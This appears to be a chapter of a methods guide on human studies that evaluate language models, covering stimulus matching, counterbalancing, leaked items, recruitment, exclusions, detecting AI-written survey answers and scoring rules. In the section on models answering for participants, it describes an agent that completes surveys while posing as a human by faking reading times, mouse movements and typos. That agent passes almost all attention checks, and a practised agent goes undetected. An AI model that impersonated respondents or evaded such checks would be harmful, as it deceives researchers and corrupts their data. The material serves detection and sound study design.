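The two sentences differ only in the verb, and only "is" agrees with "key". If people prefer the first sentence, the reason can't be that it is shorter or about a more familiar subject.

Matching also makes it easy to compare people with a language model, which gives every sentence a probability. The log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Both sentences start with "The key to the cabinets", so those terms cancel, and at the verb the difference is

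log p(is | The key to the cabinets) − log p(are | The key to the cabinets)

A positive difference means the model favours the grammatical verb. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) uses this test and points out that it is very lenient. A model that assigns a probability of 0.21 to "is" and 0.20 to "are" would pass, although it hardly distinguishes them.

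Matched pairs can lead to a different conclusion from single sentences. One team asked models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatical, and concluded that the models tended to say yes and couldn't tell which were grammatical. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) compared the probability of each of these sentences with that of its partner. The less surprising a sentence was relative to its partner, the more likely people were to accept it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for two models. A general tendency to say yes can't affect this comparison. But the reanalysis also replaced the models' answers with probabilities, so matching may not explain the whole change.

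Whole texts are harder to match. When the hospital tests whether explaining medical terms helps, the letters with explanations will be longer, and patients may understand more just because they spend more time reading. The hospital could add the same amount of other text to the letters without explanations, or accept the difference in length and test both versions as patients would receive them.

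Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, had people and models write feedback on things like a friend's piano playing. They told the models to be brief so that their replies would be about as long as people's. Models don't always follow such instructions closely, so it still helps to measure the lengths. Some comparisons used more closely matched replies, which came from the same type of writer and addressed the same situation but had different goals, such as being kind or being informative. Evaluators picked the reply written for the stated goal about 66% of the time when people had written both, and 75% when models had.

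### Counterbalancing with two lists

A patient who has read model A's version of a letter can't read model B's version as if it were new, and may do better the second time, as Holderried and colleagues' readers did. A two-list design avoids this problem.

| Letter | List 1 | List 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand surgery | Model A | Model B |
| Hip replacement | Model B | Model A |
| Skin clinic | Model A | Model B |
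| Heart clinic | Model B | Model A |

The hospital randomly gives each patient one of the lists and shuffles the order of the letters. Each patient reads every letter once, half of them written by each model, and across the lists every letter is tested in both versions.

Suppose model A's versions raise comprehension by 5 points more than model B's, but the hand and skin letters are 10 points easier than the others. On list 1, model A has the easy letters and comes out 15 points ahead. On list 2, model B has them and model A comes out 5 points behind. The average of +15 and −5 is 5, the true difference. If more patients complete one list than the other, the hospital should work out the difference for each list and then average the two, because pooling all the answers would give one model more answers on the easy letters. Comparing three models this way requires three lists.

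Models need similar precautions, since the order of the options can affect their answers. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* shuffled the right and wrong options for every question. Van Noord and Voors gave each model every puzzle six times, once for each order of the clues. This wouldn't work with people, who would remember the puzzle. The six orders produced 1,200 answers per model for the 200 test puzzles, but the two researchers still treated these as 200 items in their statistics.

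### Stimuli that separate models

Two models often give the same answer to a randomly chosen item, which makes the item useless for telling which model is better. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgements*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2023) therefore searched for sentences on which models disagreed.

One study compared nine language models, from simple tables of word-pair frequencies to GPT-2, released in 2019, to find which model's sentence probabilities best matched people's sense of what someone might say or write. On random pairs of eight-word sentences, the models mostly gave the higher probability to the same sentence, and they did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices.

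The team then built harder pairs in two ways. First, it searched real text for a sentence that was fairly probable under model 1 but very improbable under model 2, and paired it with a sentence for which the reverse was true. Second, it started with a real sentence and replaced its words one at a time, lowering the sentence's probability under one model while keeping it at least as high as the original's under the other. For example, "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" became "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". The new sentence was much less probable than the original under GPT-2, but at least as probable under another model, ELECTRA.

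Golan and colleagues recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States, in ten groups of ten, and gave each group its own set of 165 sentence pairs. Participants chose the sentence they would be "more likely to encounter in the world" and said how confident they were. The researchers randomised the order of the pairs and the side of the screen each sentence appeared on, and nobody saw the same sentence twice in the pairs built from altered sentences. Twelve pairs were checks that paired a normal sentence with a scrambled copy, and the researchers replaced 21 people who got more than one wrong.

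The new pairs separated the models clearly. In one pair, GPT-2 rated "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" as more probable than "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand", while ELECTRA rated the sentence about rust higher and all ten participants chose it. GPT-2 still matched people's choices best overall, and the simplest models did worse than chance on pairs of altered sentences. But every model failed to predict people's choices when an altered sentence appeared beside its original. People usually chose the original, even though the model rated the altered sentence at least as probable.

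Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with current models, but Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) later applied the same idea to eight chat models, including GPT-4-Turbo, in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*. They started with 30,000 instructions in each of four areas. For each pair of models, they picked the ten instructions per area that produced the least similar answers, and 13 postgraduates chose the better answers. This took only 280 comparisons per area. The overall ranking had the same top five, in the same order, as Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on a very large number of votes.

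In a further test on mathematics, the selected items ranked seven models in almost the same order as a full benchmark did (rank correlation 0.96, compared with 0.79 for random items). This is encouraging, but the comparison used only seven models and one random draw, and a different draw might have had a higher correlation.

In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested ten reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models to give better ones. They selected 450 pairs of answers on which reward models disagreed most, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to settle the disagreements, with no human judges. The resulting ranking differed substantially from that of RewardBench 2, an established benchmark. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary benchmarks overestimate some reward models,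 but the difference could also arise because the selected pairs are unusual or because Claude made mistakes.

### What the selected items can't show

In Luo and colleagues' study, the best reward model agreed with the judge 91.6% of the time and the worst 24.9%. These scores show which models are better but not how good any of them is, so the low score doesn't mean that the worst model usually makes bad choices. The test items were pairs of answers that two models ranked differently. One of the two models must be wrong on each item, so the average score will be about 50% however good the models are. The ten scores average 49.9%.

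Testing only the items on which two models differ most can also exaggerate the size of the difference. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 letters and tests only the 100 on which the models' rewrites differ most. If patients prefer model A's version 80% of the time on these and have no preference on the other 900, they prefer it only 53% of the time across all 1,000.

Selected items can be unusual in other ways. In Golan and colleagues' study, at least nine of ten participants agreed on 52.2% of the random pairs but on only 36.6% of the real-sentence pairs chosen to divide the models. Evidently, some sentences that divide models also divide people. When Feng and colleagues selected writing tasks purely by disagreement, four of the top ten were about poetry, so they penalized tasks that resembled ones already chosen.

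*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset about identifying speakers' attributes from text, deliberately included many items on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the original labels. People then relabeled these items. Wherever the original label was right, Claude had already got the item wrong, so, as the paper warns, its score on the finished set isn't comparable with other models'.

*DISCO* (2025) keeps this efficiency by selecting the benchmark items on which models disagree most and using the responses to predict a model's score on the full benchmark, instead of treating accuracy on the selected items as the result. In a human study, the simplest solution is to also include a random sample of items and use it for any claim about how often something happens.

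### Marks that gave the answer away

Items can reveal their answers by accident. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found this in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes explanations of latents. The judge in a fuzzing test decides whether marked tokens fit an explanation, and a typical run has 20 snippets that activate the latent (positives) and five that don't (negatives). Always answering yes would be right 80% of the time, so Chen uses balanced accuracy:

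balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positives answered yes + share of negatives answered no)

Always answering yes now scores 0.5.

The problem was how the software placed the marks. In each positive, it marked every token on which the latent's activation was at least 30% of its maximum in the snippet. In each negative, it marked n random tokens, where n was the average number of active tokens in the positives, rounded up. Because n included weakly active tokens, which the software didn't mark in the positives, the negatives had more marks on average.

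Suppose every positive example for some latent has four active tokens, with activations of 10, 4, 1 and 0.5. Only the 10 and the 4 reach the threshold of 3, so each positive example has two marked tokens, while each negative example has four. A participant who notices this difference can answer every item correctly without knowing what the latent represents.

Chen examined 1,001 runs on 500 latents from GPT-2 small. Negative snippets had 3.6 marks on average, and positive snippets had 1.9. A rule that used only the number of marks, answering no when a snippet had exactly n and yes otherwise, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the model judges, which read the explanation and the text.

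That rule depends on n, a construction setting that the judge doesn't see. Chen therefore looked for a rule that used only the marks visible in a run, and found one that gives a yes whenever a snippet has fewer marks than the most heavily marked snippet in the run. It scored 0.905, but Chen had chosen it after looking at the data. Chen then preregistered a test of the unchanged rule on 500 new latents, where it scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the judges. On 27 runs from another model, Gemma, it scored 0.837 against 0.794, but that is too few runs to be conclusive.

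Neuronpedia keeps the judges' answers but not the marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the published code. The code gave the same marks and reproduced the stored order of items in all 2,030 runs that Chen checked, but Neuronpedia may have used a different version of it.

The judges were not necessarily counting marks. Chen rebuilt the items so that negatives had the same patterns of marks as positives, and the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, no better than chance. One judge, Llama 3.1 70B, probably wasn't using the marks, because its score changed by only 0.001. Nobody could have known this from its original score.

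Chen concludes that little can be learned about the explanations from the level of these scores, but that published rankings haven't been shown to be wrong. Chen could rescore only one published gap between two autoencoders, and it hardly changed with the rebuilt items. Chen also tested whether another cue, the position of the most active token, changed how latents ranked, and found no clear sign that it did. But the test was weak. When Chen planted the cue in half the latents, the test missed it in all 200 attempts, so rankings could still be wrong in ways the test wouldn't detect.

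### Running the same check on human tasks

Researchers can check a human task in the same way before recruiting anyone. They write simple rules that choose answers using only surface features that result from how the items were made, and calculate how often each rule is right. In intruder detection with five texts, one rule could pick the text with the most highlighted tokens, and another the text whose highlights are closest to the start. Each should be right about 20% of the time, the same as guessing. In the hospital's comprehension test, a rule could always choose the longest answer. The hospital could also give a few people the questions without the letter, to see which they can answer from general knowledge.

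Chen gives a formula for the highest balanced accuracy that any rule using only a particular cue can reach:

maximum = ½ × (1 + TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how differently the cue is distributed in positives and negatives. For a cue that is either present or absent, TV is the difference between the proportion of positives that have it and the proportion of negatives that do. If 90% of negatives and 10% of positives have four marks, TV is 0.8 and a rule based on having four marks can reach 0.9. If the proportions are equal, TV is 0 and no such rule can beat chance.

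The best response to a cue is to rebuild the items without it. If researchers have already collected the data, they can report the rule's score beside the participants' score and examine the items the rule gets wrong. Participants who do just as well on those items probably weren't relying on the cue. This matters especially when a study gives feedback during practice, because people can learn to use a cue without being able to describe it.

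When a study asks participants to read explanations of latents, some participants should get the explanation of a different latent as a control. Chen ran this control with a judge called Jev, which predicted how strongly a latent would respond to each token. On snippets without the position cue, Jev's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it had the right explanation and at 0.013 when it had the wrong one.

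### Items written by language models

A language model can write hundreds of scenarios in minutes, but they may be less varied than they look. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models tend to give similar answers to open-ended requests. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?* (2025) notes habits in model-written conversations such as repetitive turn-taking and systematic use of "oh". A reader might not notice these habits in one short exchange, but a hundred such conversations would cover a much narrower range than a hundred real ones.

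Readers can't always recognise model-written text. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that people couldn't distinguish fake product reviews written by a model from real ones. Differences in style between conditions can still distort results. If doctors write all the accurate letters in a study and a model writes all the misleading ones, participants may score well by responding to style rather than accuracy, so the same kind of writer should produce both.

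Model-written items can also suit models better than people, as Qwen3's clues did in the Wavelength study. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), two sizes of Llama model rated human-written summaries 0.57 and 1.06 points below the average for model-written ones. The human summaries may have been worse, so this doesn't prove bias, but it's a reason not to let a model alone decide which items to keep. A model could accept items that people would reject, as happened with Golan and colleagues' altered sentences.

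If a model writes both the questions and the answer key, its mistakes end up in the key. A similar model may then get credit for repeating them, while a person who gives the right answer is marked wrong. Someone who hasn't seen the model's answers should write the key.

### Items leaked into training data

Reusing published items saves work and lets researchers compare new results with old ones. Zhao and Hawkins, for example, took their scenarios from a 2020 study that had already collected people's responses. But a model's training data may include published items, or even discussions of the results.

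*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) shows why a good match with people on familiar items can be misleading. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini, gave moral ratings similar to people's on 30 scenarios that were probably in their training data or close to it. The researchers then made small wording changes that altered the meaning. People rated setting traps for stray cats as wrong but setting them for rats as acceptable, whereas the models rated both as wrong. People also rated a campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than one to free the wrongfully convicted, while the models rated the two about the same. Leakage could explain these results, but the models might also miss small wording changes in scenarios they weren't trained on. The models tested are also well behind today's best.

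Sometimes researchers can estimate how much a leaked source would help. Van Noord and Voors used an ordinary text-search program to match their clues against the Wikipedia descriptions of all 2,087 candidate words. It ranked the right word first for 69.0% of the puzzles, while the better of the two people who attempted all 200 got 61.0%. The clues were evidently still close to Wikipedia's wording, even after the authors had rewritten them.

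The paper argues that exposure to Wikipedia can't be enough to solve the puzzles, since every open-weight model scored below 40%. That is fair for those models, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8%, and some of that score could come from remembering Wikipedia. Writing new clues for the same words without consulting the Wikipedia pages would help test this.

New items may be harder than the published ones, so it's best to give both sets to people as well. If a model falls from 90% on the published items to 70% on the new ones, while people fall from 80% to 75%, 5 points of the model's 20-point drop could be due to difficulty. The other 15 would be consistent with leakage, though the new wording might also be harder for the model for some other reason. People may have seen famous items too, so researchers should ask participants whether they recognise any.

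## Recruiting participants and keeping the groups comparable

The hospital's letters are for its patients, so patients are the best people to test them on. Many researchers can't recruit the people their conclusions are about, so they use people who are easier to find or cheaper to pay. The results then apply to the intended group only as far as the two groups are alike.

### Who takes part

Researchers usually recruit crowd workers, who do short online tasks for money. However, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that crowd workers may know more about technology, and be more used to experiments, than the people a study is meant to represent. For example, they can show whether a letter is clear to adults who are comfortable online, but an 80-year-old waiting for a hip replacement may find the same letter much harder.

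Experts are necessary when ordinary readers can't tell whether an answer is correct, for example when it gives a drug dose. But a surgeon is a poor judge of whether patients will understand a letter, because the surgeon already knows the terms. Experts are also expensive. In Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, one researcher describes testing an AI tool for legal work on law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Students may need more help than lawyers do, so the tool could benefit lawyers less.

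Researchers sometimes serve as their own participants, as Paulo and Belrose did in their intruder task. Such participants are motivated and know what to look for, so if they can't find a pattern in a latent, other people probably can't either. If they do find one, that is weaker evidence that other people could, partly because the researchers know what result they are hoping for.

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people and interviewed 16 who had run, or were running, studies of how access to a language model changes what people can do. The interviews covered 16 studies, seven of them at least partly about misuse. Researchers studying misuse can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, who have different motives and take different risks.

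Experience with AI also matters. One interviewee expected complete novices to gain little from a model, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning to use it. The guidelines recommend measuring this experience before assigning anyone to a group, then randomising separately within each level of experience. The hospital could sort patients by whether they use a chatbot every week, then split each set at random between the groups.

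### Consent, pay and exclusions

Participants should know that a study involves AI and that the researchers will record their conversations, and they should tick the consent box themselves. Researchers can't explain everything in advance in a study like that of Velez and colleagues, whose chatbot argued covertly. The guidelines accept deception if an ethics board approves it and the researchers tell participants afterwards. The guidelines also suggest offering the control group the AI tool after the study.

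Pay affects who volunteers. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) advise against paying so much that people feel unable to refuse, and note that payment may attract people who care mainly about the money. Paying too little also causes problems, especially if one group's work is less pleasant than the other's.

Most online studies include attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, and drop people who fail. The guidelines call for researchers to register their exclusion rules in advance, report how many people they excluded and why, and run the analysis with and without the excluded participants. Otherwise a team could try several rules and keep the one that gives the best result.

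Even an exclusion rule set in advance can distort the comparison if participants take the check after reading the letter. Suppose models A and B write equally clear letters, and each is read by a group of 100 patients. In each group, 80 are confident readers who get 75% of the questions right, and 20 are weaker readers who get 25% right, for an average of 65%. Model B's letter is longer, so 15 of its weaker readers lose patience and fail the check, while only five of model A's do. After the exclusions, model A's group averages 67% and model B's 72%. Model B's letter now seems clearer because its length caused more of the weaker readers to be excluded. Giving participants the check before the letter avoids this.

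After a technical failure in the medical-advice trial, Bean, Payne and colleagues replaced 98 participants and changed the rule for when to stop collecting data. Replacing people is reasonable if a fault occurs at random, but if it occurs mostly in long conversations, for example, the replacements will differ from the people they replace. Changing the stopping rule is a concern because researchers who can see the results could stop as soon as they like them. Collecting a fixed number of responses per group, 600 in this trial, makes that much harder.

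### When a model answers for the participant

If patients ask a chatbot to answer a hospital's comprehension questions about a letter, the hospital measures the chatbot's understanding instead of the patients', and nearly any letter would look clear. A human baseline would have the same problem if participants used a chatbot, because the study would then compare one model with another.

Some participants use AI to answer individual questions. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. In a pilot for *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. This may indicate AI use, but people also copy and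 paste for innocent reasons. Model-written answers can be "suspiciously nice" (Zulkey, 2024, *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*), which would be a serious problem for a study asking what people dislike about a text.

Westwood tested a more extreme case, a program that completes a whole survey without a person. It gives a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini in most tests) an invented age, income, education and home state, and keeps a record of the model's earlier answers so that later answers are consistent with them. It also imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. According to *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, such checks are weak against language models because researchers designed them to catch careless or confused people, and language models are good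 at following complex instructions.

Westwood showed that this kind of fraud is possible, but not that it is common. The best measurement so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They put 12 detection tests into a survey and gave it to 211 people in person, to several AI agents, and to participants from seven online platforms. Five of the tests flagged many agents and hardly any of the in-person participants. They then counted everyone who failed at least one of those five.

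| Source of participants | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate was not significantly different from the in-person rate, though with 200 people the true figure could be from about 3.5% to 10%. Some of the online failures may also have come from people who pasted text or looked up answers, not from automated respondents. On Mechanical Turk, the problem was large enough to change a result. Participants there rated using AI to fill in surveys as much more ethical than the in-person group did (2.33 against 0.86). Without the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no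 longer significantly different from the in-person average.

Researchers disagree about how serious the threat is. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for that study and built the detector. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine the tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue, in a letter that PNAS rejected, that Westwood and others overstate their case. One member of that group works for Prolific and another used to advise it. But Zhang and colleagues, working independently, also found that Prolific's rate was near the in-person rate and Mechanical Turk's was far above every other source's, so the choice of platform matters a great deal.

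The tests that still work check for differences in how people and software complete a survey, such as typing patterns, or for answers that show more knowledge than a person would have. Others use instructions that software can read but people can't see, though someone with a screen reader might hear them. None of the five effective tests was an ordinary attention check. It's best to combine several tests. It's also best to try them first on people known to be human, because more than 16% of the in-person group failed some of the tests that the team rejected.

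Researchers should also vary their tests and avoid revealing them in advance. One agent, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey, was never caught. It cost $6.23 to run per survey and earned only $1, but a study that pays $20 might be a more attractive target. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their tests may miss people who use a model only to improve their own answers. A small study like the hospital's would avoid both agents and model-assisted answers by handing patients a tablet in the waiting room.

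### Keeping the model out of the control group

A related problem in studies that give a model to only one group is that the other participants can get one too. An interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study contrasted this with a drug trial, where people in the control group probably can't get the drug on their own.

Suppose a model raises the scores of people who use it by 10 points. In the group with access, 90% use it, but so do 30% of the controls. The difference between the groups will be only 10 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 6 points. Researchers can work backwards:

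effect of using the model = difference in scores / difference in the share who used it

Here that gives 6 / 0.6 = 10. The result applies to people whose use of the model depended on their group, and it assumes that being in a group made no other difference to their scores. This may be false, because people in the control group who know that the other group has the model might give up early, or work harder to prove that they don't need AI.

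The guidelines therefore treat the comparison of all participants in their assigned groups (6 points here) as the main result and the corrected figure as a further check. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested monitoring the control group, lending them restricted laptops, and offering an amnesty at the end for people who admit to using AI. An amnesty is a good way to find out how much cheating there was, but dropping those who confess makes the groups less comparable, because the people who turned to AI may be the ones who were struggling.

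Sometimes the control group should have access to AI. If a hospital's doctors already use a chatbot to draft letters, comparing doctors who use a new model with unaided doctors would exaggerate what the hospital would gain by adopting it.

Dropout can also make the groups less comparable. The guidelines give the example of control participants who find the tasks hardest and leave, so that the remaining controls are more skilled. This would normally shrink the apparent effect of AI, because the participants with AI would be compared with a stronger group, although the guidelines say it would inflate the effect. Researchers should report dropout for each group and compare the starting skills of those who left and those who stayed.

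The model may also change during the study. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model began refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone at the same point in the study, the comparison between groups can still be fair, but the result describes a mixture of two versions. If some participants finish before the update and others start after it, they have effectively had different treatments. Researchers can reduce the risk by using a fixed version, recording it for every session, and running all the groups over the same period.

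### Developers who won't work without AI

The clearest example of people avoiding the control condition comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. For Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on projects they already knew well. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, task by task, whether the developer could use AI. They paid $150 an hour and used screen recordings to check that people followed the rule. The measure was

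S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

so −50% would mean that tasks took half as long with AI allowed.

Over 246 tasks, S was +19%, meaning that AI slowed the developers down. They had forecast −24%, and even after the study they estimated −20%. Experts in economics and machine learning, who could earn up to $50 for an accurate forecast, expected −39% and −38% respectively. The developers reported their own working times, so the main measure wasn't fully objective, but they evidently didn't report times to match their belief that AI had helped.

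METR began a second trial in August 2025, paying $50 an hour to ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) estimates that using AI changed the time tasks took by −18% for the returning developers (95% confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). These estimates suggest a speed-up, but METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for its size.

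Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to join. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI.

For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference on six of them and cuts the time to one hour on the other four. Across all ten tasks, S is 16/20 − 1, or −20%. If the developer submits only the first six, S is zero even when random assignment works perfectly, because the tasks on which AI helps were never in the trial.

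METR therefore thinks its new estimates probably understate the real speed-up. It believes the main cause is that developers now expect more from AI, but the cut in pay probably contributed. Both changed between the trials, so their effects are hard to separate. The first trial had the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore also make AI look less helpful than it was, even in early 2025.

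Developers also had trouble saying how long a task had taken if they had set an AI agent to work on it, because they often did something else while they waited.

All the alternatives that METR lists have problems. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive sessions might persuade more people to accept the no-AI condition. Giving all developers the same fixed tasks would stop them from choosing their own, but the tasks would be less like their real work. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would make them less selective about tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more developers to detect the same effect.

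Researchers can avoid the need for a control group by asking people how much AI helps them, but the answers are hard to trust. In a later survey by METR (2026), technical workers thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers' estimates were in the first trial.

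### Strict thresholds or detailed description

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* organises its advice around five kinds of question about a study:

- Construct validity: does the outcome measure what the researchers say it measures?
- Internal validity: did access to AI cause the difference between the groups?
- External validity: which other people, tasks and models does the result apply to?
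- Statistical conclusion validity: how large is the effect, and how certain is it?
- Transparency, repeatability and verification: can outsiders see what the researchers did and check it?

A study can do well on one of the five questions and badly on another. For example, METR's second trial randomised its tasks properly, but its results don't extend to the tasks that developers held back. Each of the 33 guidelines addresses at least one of the questions. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

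Its most demanding guideline is to require p < 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims that AI causes an effect. Suppose researchers run 100 trials, AI has a real effect in ten of them, and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With a threshold of 0.05, they will find about eight real effects and 4.5 false ones, so over a third of their discoveries will be wrong. With a threshold of 0.005, about 5% will be wrong.

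The price is a larger sample. For two equal groups, the approximate number of people needed in each is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations, z₁ is 1.96 for a threshold of 0.05 and 2.81 for 0.005, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The guidelines suggest planning for a d of 0.3 to 0.4 when there is no better estimate. With d = 0.4, each group needs 99 people at the usual threshold and 167 at the stricter one. With d = 0.3, the stricter threshold takes 296.

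Few teams have that many participants. The median sample in the studies Paskov and colleagues discussed was 110 people in total. With two equal groups, a study of that size has a little over a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 at the 0.05 level, and just under a 25% chance at 0.005. The guidelines allow a less strict threshold for direct repeats of earlier studies and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group, but neither exception helps a small team doing something new.

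Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran a pilot with ten participants, think such studies shouldn't aim for formal tests. They think people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for a yes-or-no answer to mean much. They recommend dividing the task into stages that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one, and recording the number and type of mistakes at each stage. They also recommend that observers note how people use the model. Unlike an average score, these observations can reveal why a model helps or gets in the way.

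They are right that this detail is valuable, but differences between people aren't a good reason to give up on testing. Random assignment spreads those differences over both groups, and a larger sample reduces the noise they add. Descriptive studies also need large samples. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that at least 100 people might be a reasonable start for detecting something that happens about 1% of the time, but a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including even one case. About 300 people would raise that chance to 95%.

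A strict threshold makes false claims of an effect rarer, but in a study of limited size it also makes a real effect easier to miss. If the effect is dangerous, missing it may be worse than a false alarm. A small trial that fails to reach p < 0.005 is therefore reassuring only if its confidence interval rules out an effect large enough to matter. Under the guidelines, researchers should report confidence intervals and exact p-values, and label weaker evidence "suggestive" instead of dismissing it.

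The hospital could probably find the sentences that confuse people by watching ten patients read a letter aloud. To claim that model A's letters are clearer than model B's, it would need to randomly assign a few hundred patients to read letters from one model or the other.

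## Turning responses into scores

The function that turns patients' responses into numbers can change which model scores highest. Before seeing the data, the hospital should therefore choose a function that fits the decision it has to make.

### Accuracy against an answer key

For comprehension questions, the usual score is accuracy:

accuracy = (answers that match the key) / (all answers)

If 50 patients answer ten questions each and 410 of the 500 answers match the answer key, accuracy is 82%. A mistake in the key can change this figure considerably. Suppose one question asks when to take off the dressing, and 45 patients correctly answer day 10, as the letter says. The doctor who wrote the key was thinking of a different operation and put day 14, which the other five patients chose. Correcting the key removes five right answers and adds 45, so accuracy rises to 90%.

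It helps if two people write the answer key separately from the doctor's original letter, then settle any differences. The rule for combining their answers can also affect the scores. In the medical-advice trial, a condition counted if any of the four doctors had listed it. If only conditions listed by all four had counted, the models and the participants would have scored the same or lower.

Evaluators also need a rule for unusable answers. In CogBattery, Hou and colleagues counted 238 replies as wrong because their program couldn't find an answer in them, which hardly matters among more than 366,000 records. But in Hong and Roth's simulation test, a model judge often gave no guess, and counting those cases as wrong produced more than half of the apparent benefit of explanations.

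### Mean ratings

A mean rating is the sum of the ratings divided by their number. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes several human evaluations that other teams later repeated. In one, people rated the readability of question-answer pairs about children's stories on a scale from 1 to 5. The mean rating was 4.95 for the reference pairs, 4.71 for a new system's pairs and 4.08 for an older system's.

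Averaging ratings treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may not suit the decision the scores will inform. Here are two sets of 100 invented ratings for the clarity of a letter.

| | Ratings | Mean | Share rating it 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 patients give 4, 30 give 1 | 3.1 | 70% |
| Model B | 40 patients give 5, 60 give 3 | 3.8 | 40% |

Model B has the higher mean, but more patients found model A's letter clear. A hospital that worries most about patients who can't understand their letter at all should probably still choose model B, because nobody rated its letter below 3. Publishing the number of patients who gave each rating lets readers apply their own rule for choosing between the models.

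### Best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, participants see several outputs together and mark the best and the worst. Each model's score is

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / (times shown)

If 60 patients each choose the best and worst of four models' versions of a letter, and 20 choose model A's as the best and five as the worst, model A scores (20 − 5)/60 = 0.25. Bai and colleagues used this rule in a 2021 study of summaries. The reference summaries scored 0.26, the team's own system 0.06, and two other systems −0.13 and −0.18.

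Every comparison adds one "best" and one "worst" vote, so the scores always sum to zero, apart from rounding, even if all four summaries are terrible. The scores also depend on which models are compared. If the hospital adds a very bad fifth model, that model will collect most of the "worst" votes and the other models' scores will rise, although their summaries have not improved.

Average rank has the same limitation, and ties need careful handling. In another of the studies, people ranked two systems' summaries, and both got rank 1 if the summaries were identical. The average ranks were 1.38 and 1.57. Without ties, they would add up to 3. Each tie lowers the total for that item by 1, so the actual total of 2.95 means that about 5% of the comparisons were ties.

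### The Bradley-Terry model

When participants choose between two outputs at a time, the simplest score is the win rate. With more than two models, win rates are hard to compare because some models may have faced stronger opponents. The Bradley-Terry model deals with this by giving each model a strength, chosen so that the differences in strength predict the choices as well as possible. If models A and B have strengths a and b,

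P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

and therefore

a − b = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that A wins. A 60% win rate gives ln(0.6/0.4), or a gap of 0.41. This is a difference in log-odds. Many leaderboards convert it to the Elo scale used in chess by multiplying by 400/ln 10, or about 174, which makes the gap about 70 points.

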